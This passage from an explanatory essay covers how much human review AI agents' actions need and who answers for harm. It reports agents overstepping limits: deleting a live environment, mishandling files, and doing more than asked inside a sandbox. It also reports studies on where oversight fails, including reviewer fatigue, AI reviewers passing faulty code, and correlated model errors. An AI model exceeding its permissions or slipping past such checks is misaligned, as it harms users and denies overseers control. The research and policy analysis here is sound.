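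A vaguer brief can have the same effect as new permissions. Design Conductor ran into trouble when it had no limit on cycles per instruction, and Krishna and colleagues concluded that a specification has to be tight and measurable. To see what a brief leaves open, an engineer can run it five times and compare the results. If the chips' power draw varies from 0.8 to 1.3 watts, the brief has probably left power open. Five similar chips would be weaker evidence that the brief settles the design, because the agent may apply the same unstated preference every time. The engineer should also check the agent's notes for any weight or target that doesn't come from the brief.

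### Values in every formula

One objection to this test is that if every formula contains value judgments, perhaps every calculation is a decision and the distinction doesn't exist. Laufer and colleagues found value judgments throughout the process of optimization, including in what people choose to measure. A transit planner, for example, might describe a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level.

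Laufer and colleagues are right about the values, but a person chooses many of them before the software runs. Suppose the planner considers wheelchair access and leaves it out of the model. The planner has then decided how much access matters before the software finds the cheapest bus timetable, and a critic can find that choice in the instructions and dispute it. If the planner forgot about wheelchair users, the question is still open when the software starts, and its choice of timetable may settle it badly.

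The objection does expose a limit of the test, because someone with no right to settle a question can still write clear instructions. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulatory fine. Treating the fine as a single number to optimize hides the official procedures that normally produce it and the question of who should control it. If an official sets every weight alone, the software has nothing left to settle, even if the choice belonged to a legislature. The test would correctly classify the software's work as calculation, but it wouldn't show that the official had exceeded their authority.

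### Small choices that add up

Many immaterial choices can together produce a material result. Suppose a coding agent merges 200 changes in a year, and each one raises the cost of running a service by 0.5%. No single change is large enough to need review, but together they multiply the bill by about 2.7. A company can address this by applying the three questions to the running total as well as to each change. In this example, nobody gave instructions allowing the bill to nearly triple, nobody considered the total before the changes went live, and the money is plainly material. Trading firms similarly limit the whole position as well as the size of each order.

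Adding up the effects of separate choices doesn't work if one choice changes the next. Laufer and colleagues describe a city that chooses its road tolls and carpool lanes separately, although both affect how many people drive. They also discuss predictive policing, in which software sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime.

In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day, the program sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol records one more there. After 30 days, the totals are 41 and 10. Each day's choice follows the rule exactly, so anyone who tested one day at a time would find only calculation. But over the month, the program sends every patrol to the same district, which the person who wrote the rule may never have intended.

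Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a numerical warning for a related problem that they call automation debt. They work at the AI lab of Santander, a bank, and worry that a process can become fragile even if each of its tasks was safe to automate separately. Their measure is:

ρ = time spent on automated tasks ÷ time spent on all tasks

The test triggers a warning when ρ reaches 0.80, unless a regulator requires human involvement in at least one of the tasks. In the loan example, automating all five tasks gives a ρ of 1.00 and triggers the warning. If a person supervises the underwriting (the assessment of whether to lend), ρ falls to 0.80, which still triggers the warning unless a regulator requires that supervision.

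However, the time a step takes is a poor guide to its importance. If a program takes two minutes to approve or refuse a loan and people spend 30 minutes on the paperwork, ρ is about 0.06, even though the program determines who gets the money. A company can use ρ as a reason to review a whole process, but not to identify the decisions in it. Someone also has to know which total to watch, such as the number of men among the doctors generated for the hospital drama, who were nearly all male.

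### A yes-or-no answer to a matter of degree

Each of the three questions is a matter of degree. A brief can be slightly vague, and a reviewer can pay some attention but not much. An extra $4 on a bill doesn't matter to most customers, but it becomes significant if a million pay it.

A company still has to decide, yes or no, whether someone will consider a choice before it takes effect. How thoroughly they consider it can depend on how easily people can reverse or verify the result.

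Replacing the line with a score still requires choosing a cutoff. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score four risks of automating a job from 0 to 1, and they restrict automation if any score reaches 0.70 or the weighted average reaches 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes each separate check but fails on the average, so the second limit is a sensible way to catch several moderate risks at once. But a job that averages 0.59 is still treated differently from one that averages 0.60, and the researchers describe their weights as an expert judgment that other organisations may want to change.

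Their more useful idea for borderline cases is to set a date for reassessing them. In one example, a job has a regulatory risk of 0.62, which they expect to rise by 0.05 a year. The company may automate the job now but must reassess it after three years, when the projected score is 0.77. That is rather late, because at the same rate the score would reach 0.70 after about 19 months. The projections don't show this because they are made only for one, three and five years ahead. A company that borrows the idea should base the date on when it expects the answer to change, and reassess sooner if unapproved actions start appearing in the log.

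## How much human review a decision needs

Once a company knows which of its system's choices are consequential decisions, it must decide how closely a person should review each one. Requiring approval for everything can wear out the reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent. One refers five actions a day to a human reviewer, who reads each request carefully. The other refers five hundred, and by about the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is approving out of habit, so a malicious action late in the queue gets through.

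### From approving everything to approving nothing

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains a framework, published in July 2026, for choosing between full approval, no approval and the options in between. It has five levels:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Supplies information at most | Do the work |
| 1. Advisory | Makes a proposal | Decide and act, using the proposal as one input |
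| 2. Approved | Prepares an action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action |
| 3. Bounded | Acts within pre-set limits | Set the limits, stop the machine if necessary and audit a sample afterwards |
| 4. Full autonomy | Acts | Learn of the action afterwards, if at all |

A person is in the loop at level 2 and on the loop at level 3. The highest level allowed for an action depends on five criteria:

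- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. The framework treats this as the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo is only a cost.
- **Time available:** whether the action can wait as long as a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether there is an independent check for the property that matters.
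- **Exposure to tampering:** whether an adversary could influence the machine's inputs, or the action changes the checking system itself.

Level 4 is only for actions with minor consequences, a fast automatic undo, a good independent check and little exposure to tampering. An action that fails one of these conditions can still be level 3. So can an action that is too urgent for review, if it is easy to undo or check. Level 2 is for serious or hard-to-undo actions that can wait for a reviewer. The machine may only advise when an action has no good independent check and is either serious or exposed to tampering. People always decide on changes to the specification and the limits.

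The framework covers only software security, so using it for chips, films and trades stretches it. It still gives sensible answers for one choice from each field:

| Choice | Consequence | Can people undo it? | Time for review | Independent check | Exposure to tampering | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking layout A or B for tape-out | High | Not after tape-out | Days | None for which layout suits the product | Low | 1 |
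| Generating a passer-by's face for a finished film | Usually low | Not fully after release | Days | None that covers every living person | Low | 2 |
| Sending one small order to fill a customer's request | Low | No | A fraction of a second | Yes, a comparison with the customer's order | High, because other traders influence prices | 3 |
| Deleting a live environment to repair a fault | High | Only if a backup exists | Usually minutes | Yes, for whether customers are using it | Low, unless the agent reads text from outsiders | 2 |

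Some actions fit more than one level. The choice of layout is serious and can wait, which suggests level 2, but it also lacks an independent check, which suggests level 1. Level 1 is the cautious choice. It requires the engineer to see both layouts and choose one, whereas at level 2 the engineer could receive layout B with an "approve" button.

The framework leaves each organization to define "high" and "low", so two firms could put the same action at different levels without breaking the rule.

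### When a review pays for itself

A rough calculation can help with the borderline cases. Review pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose a code change has a 2% chance of an error that would cost $5,000. If reviewers catch 60% of such errors, a review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 on average, which is more than the $40 it costs. If reviewers are overloaded and catch only 30%, the review saves only $30, so it is no longer worth the cost. The review breaks even when reviewers catch 40% of such errors.

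The calculation leaves out the cost of good changes that reviewers reject by mistake. If reviewers send back 5% of good changes, and each rejection costs $200 in delay and rework, this adds about $10 to the cost of the average review. L is also smaller when a reviewer finds an error after the commitment point, because the reviewer can then prevent only the part of the loss that hasn't happened yet.

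### More changes than anyone can read

A team that makes 300 changes a day and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one needs 100 reviewer hours a day. That is 20 people reviewing for five hours each, which is more than most teams can spare.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and the average change roughly doubled in size. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

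Meta uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each change is to cause trouble. As an example of its performance, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a score worked equally well for the team with 300 changes, where a 2% error rate means six errors a day, the cost test would come out like this:

| Changes reviewed | Errors among them | Cost of review | Loss averted |
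|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 30 | 3.6 | $1,200 | $10,800 |
| The other 270 | 2.4 | $10,800 | $7,200 |
| All 300 | 6 | $12,000 | $18,000 |

Reviewing the 270 safer changes loses $3,600 a day, even though reviewing every change prevents more in losses than it costs overall. The team would do better to spend ten hours on the riskiest 30 changes and use pre-set limits and sampling for the rest.

Similarly, Meta lets some changes go live without a human reviewer if they have a low enough risk score, pass automatic checks and satisfy an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer must rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. For some kinds of recurring AI-written change, Meta also requires a record of 60 days without a production incident, and it limits how many can go live each day.

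This system had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes did, and engineers reverted them a third as often. Because only lower-risk changes qualify, these figures show that Meta can pick out fairly safe changes, but not that a human reviewer would have added nothing.

How much review a system needs also depends on how well it identifies its doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 300 tasks a day, the difference is about 29 reviews.

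### What a random sample can find

Auditing a random sample can show whether the pre-set limits are working. If 1% of items are faulty, a sample of n items has a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing no faulty ones. For 299 items that chance is just under 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

The auditor also has to recognise the fault. If auditors recognise only 60% of the faults they look at, the team needs to review 498 items for the same 95% chance of finding one.

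Sampling measures how often changes are faulty, but faulty changes still go out in the meantime. A team that makes 300 changes a day and audits 30 of them needs ten days to audit 299. If 1% of changes are faulty, about 30 faulty ones will have gone out by then. This is acceptable if people can easily undo the changes, which is why reversibility matters so much in the framework.

A company can also spot-check whether its staff understand their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI laboratory and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody on the team understands a key part, development of that piece stops until someone does. Such an audit could reveal that people have been approving work they don't understand, even if the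 work happens to be correct.

Samples and averages are both poor guides to rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 is catastrophic, a team needs to sample about 30,000 changes for a 95% chance of seeing one. Under the cost test, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a 2% chance of losing $5,000, because the average loss is $100 in both cases. But a large company can absorb many losses of $5,000, while a single loss of $100 million might bankrupt it. The company also has no good way to tell whether the chance of the larger loss is one in a million or one in 50,000. For this kind of risk, it is usually better to make the disaster impossible, for example by setting a hard limit on trades or denying an agent permission to delete live systems.

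### How often people catch mistakes

Companies are more likely to overestimate d than any other number in the cost test. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most research on how people use algorithms suggested that people could not do this reliably. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

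Many policies call for "meaningful" oversight, with much the same elements as Colorado's definition of meaningful review. But Green found that people with the power to overrule an algorithm often used that power badly, and that explanations could make them trust wrong advice more. However, child-welfare staff in one US county overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured the effect of letting people adjust recommendations. They asked 292 people, many of them students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Each received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit it unchanged, while others could adjust it.

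Predictions that people could not change were off by 17.4 percentile points on average, compared with 18.0 when people could adjust them. The difference is small, but people adjusted the worst predictions slightly less often (60%) than the others (64%), and by smaller amounts. People who could adjust the predictions still felt more confident than those who could not.

These participants had little chance of improving on the model. They saw the same facts about each student that the model had used, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier predictions had been. A person reviewing an AI agent's work can often investigate further by running the code or checking where a file came from.

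Even so, reviewers miss a lot. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't see the problem from the request alone.

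People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt. They approved 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. They approved 24% when the display showed how those same facts were connected, for example by stating that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice data. In the cost test, d would be 0.45 with the ordinary prompt and 0.76 with the best display.

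Most of that gain came from the extra information, and the difference between the log and the connected display could be due to chance. With the best display, people took about twice as long to decide as with the ordinary prompt (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work.

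*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the basic checks. The instructions warned that these checks did not cover everything. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

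Confidence was therefore a poor sign of a good review, and time and skill were better ones. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. A senior sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon could therefore raise d, but it would also raise c.

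*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Real reviewers may do better than the people in these experiments because they know their own systems, or worse because they are busier.

The limited evidence from everyday use suggests that people often approve agents' actions without careful review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "always allow" just to get rid of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than well-founded trust in the agent.

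*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt did not show what the command would do. In one of these, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains.

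### Making reviewers think before they approve

Automation bias arises partly because people who see the machine's answer first tend to start from it. One remedy is to have them record their own judgment before they see it, which the July 2026 framework requires at level 2.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the idea on 150 people, who read witness statements and judged how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty. A supposed AI system assessed two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly.

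- When the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its answer.
- When the AI was right, only 35% of the people who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen its answer.

Judging first therefore protected people from the AI's mistakes but also deprived them of its help. When people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong answer, many moved away from their own correct judgment. In the end, 43% of that whole group gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

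An organization could get more use from an engineer's first judgment by recording it. If the engineer picks layout A before learning that the tool recommends B, a second engineer can look into the disagreement. This would be too slow for 300 code changes a day but practical for a tape-out.

A company can estimate d by secretly planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find. It then removes the ones they missed before those do any harm. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, d is probably between 0.46 and 0.72. In the earlier example, a review needed a d of 0.4 to pay for itself, so the company could be fairly confident that its reviews were worthwhile.

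*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends planting faults to keep reviewers alert, but does not test whether this works. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests the effect may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one fault-free task in between. The numbers are small, but a company that planted one fault a month might learn its reviewers' catch rate without improving it.

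Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation for a long time become worse at supervising it because they practise the work less. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and helping them keep their skills. An engineering team could have its reviewers write some code without AI every month. These measures take time beyond that spent on each review.

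### Checks that run before the reviewer

Automatic checks can reduce the number of questions that reach a person. Anthropic found that running its coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do only limited damage, cut approval prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Reviewers could then give each remaining prompt more attention. The sandbox works only if its boundaries are correct, so a person should review them carefully.

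An agent can stay within those boundaries and still do things it wasn't asked to do. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than expected without leaving the workspace they had permission to use.

Good automatic checks also reduce how much human review saves. If they remove three-quarters of the errors, p falls from 2% to 0.5%. A reviewer with a d of 0.6 then averts an average loss of only $15 per change, less than the $40 the review costs. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to find, because the automatic checks missed them. Human review may still be worthwhile for a few serious changes, but reviewing every change would cost more than it saves.

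### Review by another AI model

AI reviewers are cheap and increasingly good at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on code changes with bugs that people had since confirmed. On open-source projects, the best AI reviewer mentioned the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the code was merged, so it would have caught many that the original human reviewers missed.

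Results were much worse on one large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The test also includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

AI reviewers do worse when they have to accept or reject code that looks right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, on 55 faulty patches that had passed a benchmark's official tests. Every combination accepted at least 45% of the patches. For 32 of the 55, it is debatable whether the original request called for what the patch got wrong. Shen's company makes a tool that uses AI review, though these results do little to promote it.

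Reviews by the strongest of the three models cost about nine cents each, so even a d of 0.55, which would avert $55 per change in the earlier example, easily passes the cost test. The nine models and settings together rejected sound patches in about 9% of reviews. If engineers had to investigate each of those rejections, the work would cost far more than the reviews themselves. A greater danger is that people stop reading the code because an AI has approved it.

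A model can find some of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed code they had written that contained proven security flaws, and they recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases. A review is therefore useful even if the same model does it, but the other 19 flaws would have gone through.

A different model might catch some of those. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones.

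As with the braking chip, a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more likely when both models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better AI reviewers will probably miss fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the errors they miss may be ones that the model writing the code also missed.

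A company can measure this with planted faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares how often a reviewer misses the writing model's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. Suppose 2% of changes contain an error from the writing model, and the reviewer misses 50% of those errors but only 20% of the planted faults. The ratio is 2.5. A company that relied on the planted faults alone would expect 0.4% of all changes to go out with an undetected error, when the true figure is 1%. The company has to measure the ratio again whenever it updates the writing model or the reviewer.

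To save human attention, a team may have two models check every change and send people only the changes on which the models disagree. That team should also have people review a random sample of the changes both models approved, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, two models that agree may have made the same mistake.

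## Who answers for the result

Reviewers will miss some errors, and anyone who is hurt or loses money as a result will want to know who is responsible. Being responsible can mean having caused the harm, being to blame for it, being liable for it (legally obliged to pay or face a penalty) or owing the victim an explanation.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Depending on the local law, he or his insurer may still have to pay. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that he must also answer to the child's parents by explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care. If he shrugged it off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting them.

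At Knight Capital, the technician who missed the eighth server helped cause the loss. Much of the blame arguably belongs to whoever left dead code on live servers and reused its flag. The firm was liable and paid the $12 million penalty. The chief executive had certified the controls, so he had to explain why they failed.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. The argument has five premises:

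1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
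3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while people are using it, so its maker can't predict what it will do.
4. Operators often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Some harm will therefore occur without anyone having enough control to be responsible for it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, even if it could prove that waiting times would fall on average.

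Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The law can make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance.

The third premise doesn't fit most of the cases here. Knight's router followed fixed code. An AI agent that designs a chip may be unpredictable, but the finished layout doesn't change, and the company can examine it for weeks before tape-out. So the company controls whether to make the chip, even if it couldn't have predicted the design. The argument is stronger for a trading model that keeps retraining, or for an agent that acts on a live system faster than anyone can follow.

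Nearly twenty years later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. The problem therefore involves the power of these companies as well as the difficulty of predicting what a system will do.

### Too many people to ask

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides replies to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much concern and those that find it worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that the technology creates a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. That might be true of a choice in which every option wrongs someone, but trading chip speed for battery life is hardly such a choice.

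Kiener goes further than the sceptics and argues that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused it or helped to cause it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Suppose Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear. The software occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, and that adding more contributors would not excuse either of them.

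This works well for getting explanations, but less well for getting a problem fixed. If twelve people each explain truthfully that they did their best, the victim may still receive no compensation. Kiener acknowledges that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice.

An organization can reduce the difficulty by naming an accountable owner in advance, a person or organization that answers for the system's results. The owner then has a clear duty to guard against harm, and anyone harmed knows whom to ask. Naming an owner can settle who is liable or who must explain the harm, but not who is to blame, because appointing someone doesn't make them guilty of a failure they could not have prevented.

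### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner can be unfair if that person has little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the nearest operator took the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it, and American headlines concentrated on this serious mistake. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Under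 the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots enough time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

Elish does not expect operators to be blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians had no way of knowing. Investigators had months to find the software fault before the story became public, and the manufacturer took the blame.

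Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as user error looks like a crumple zone, because it clears the technology and points to a person. But Amazon may be right that a misconfigured role caused the outage. Even then, how much blame the engineer deserves depends on what the engineer controlled:

- If the engineer knew how broad the role was and let Kiro run without confirmations, the engineer had real control and deserves some of the blame.
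- The same is true if the engineer approved the deletion after seeing a prompt which made clear that the environment was live.
- If someone else had set up the role and the engineer had no reason to suspect a problem, blaming the engineer would fit Elish's description.

Amazon's statement that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" is consistent with all three. In response, Amazon also changed the system by requiring peer review for production access. It published its account about two months after the outage, so it had time to investigate, as the Therac-25 investigators did. The wording resembles a crumple zone, but there is little public evidence that an individual engineer took the blame. The session log, the history of the role and the text of any approval prompt would show how much control the engineer had.

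### Meaningful human control

One way to avoid a crumple zone is to check that people really control a system before making them answer for it. "Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
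- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who should have properly understood the system.

Good results alone don't prove tracking, because a system can produce them for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but detected snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

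A chip team could test its design tool by changing the reason for a choice. Suppose the tool picks layout B, which saves power, for a battery-powered sensor. The team then tells it that the product is a desktop machine, where speed matters more. If the tool still picks B, it was probably not responding to the need for battery life. Knight's router failed in a similar way. It should have stopped buying when a customer's order was complete, but that information never reached it.

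Responsibility for a result can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a pilot who can't override an automatic system in an emergency may be responsible for skipping a proper check beforehand. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The vendor of a chip-design tool fails in that duty if it hides how the tool ranks layouts.

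Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a company that knowingly lets a tool pick the trade-off weight has to answer for the result.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and approval doesn't guarantee that a system meets either one. A person in the loop might only press a button when a light comes on. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list many roles for such a person, from correcting errors to serving as a "warm body". They advise lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just adding a person to it.

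One difficulty with tracking is that the theory doesn't specify whose reasons count. A design tool might respond well to a company's wish for a cheap chip and poorly to a driver's interest in one that survives a hot summer. Even a system under meaningful human control can serve a bad purpose.

### What the person can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more precise way to describe a person's influence. They borrow the idea of an oracle from the theory of computation, where it means an outside source that a program can consult during a calculation. Here the oracle is a person. A question to that person is a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The option to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three kinds of setup:

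| Setup | Real queries | Example with chip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The tool shows layout B, and the engineer can only accept it or stop the process |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The tool shows A and B, and the engineer picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The tool asks about battery life, cooling and price as it works, and the answers affect what it tries next |

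An engineer who approves every layout is in the loop, but under this scheme may be doing only trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case the same way. The bank's staff could in theory have made their own final choice, but the process worked as if they could not.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because each question reveals something about how the machine is reaching its result. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign, because after twenty exchanges it may be impossible to tell which answer led to a failure. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

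For chip design, the trade-off may be milder than that suggests, because a team can run the tool again with one answer changed. If the engineer gave ten yes-or-no answers, testing each one takes ten extra runs. But the answers may affect one another, and there are 1,024 possible combinations. An AI tool may also give different results from the same answers, so the team would have to repeat the runs. If an agent has deleted a live environment, repeating the experiment may be impossible.

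Chiodo and colleagues also discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, an Uber employee, could take over but had no other influence on the car's choices. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver was criminally liable, and Uber was not.

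To avoid such scapegoating, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed some victims to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one employer. Under the Lords' rule, victims would have lost part of their compensation whenever an employer had gone bankrupt. AI also has no obvious equivalent of asbestos exposure for measuring each party's share of responsibility.

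### Where the cases put responsibility

| Case | Who has to answer | For what |
|---|---|---|
| US automated trading | The broker with access to the exchange | Controls that stop bad orders, which its chief executive must certify |
| SCHUFA | The company that produces the score | Complying with the rules on automated decisions and explaining the score |
| ISO 26262 | The company that uses the design tool | Judging how far it can rely on the tool, and qualifying it if necessary |
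| Netflix | The production partner | Disclosing its use of generative AI and getting approval where necessary |
| Anthropic's coding team | The engineer who merges a change | The change, even if no person has read it |

Most of these rules assign the duty to whoever puts the result into effect, because that party can still stop it. SCHUFA is an exception because, although the bank could have lent OQ the money, it could not have explained the score.

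But a broker has far more control than an individual engineer. It can rebuild its router, hire more staff or stop trading. An engineer usually can't change the release schedule or the permissions system. It is fair to make engineers answer for what they could check in the time available, but someone more senior has to answer for the schedule and permissions.

### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 covers decisions such as hiring and lending. In lawsuits over unlawful discrimination in these decisions, courts must divide fault between the system's developer and the company that used it according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision and the company used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for.

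Suppose a hiring program unlawfully ranks older applicants lower, and the employer ignores complaints. If a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the employer, the developer would presumably owe $120,000 of a $200,000 award and the employer $80,000. The law leaves existing rules on joint liability in place, so an applicant may sometimes be able to collect the whole sum from one of them.

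Without further rules, a powerful vendor could avoid its share of liability by requiring every customer to sign an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's liability. The Colorado General Assembly made such a clause void if it covers a party's own part in unlawful discrimination. The ban doesn't protect a customer who used the system in a way the developer never intended, provided the developer supplied the required documentation. Both sides can still buy insurance. A company can't excuse discrimination by saying it used software to make the decision.

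These rules don't apply to chip design, so the vendor of a design tool can still try to pass its liability to customers.

### When software counts as a product

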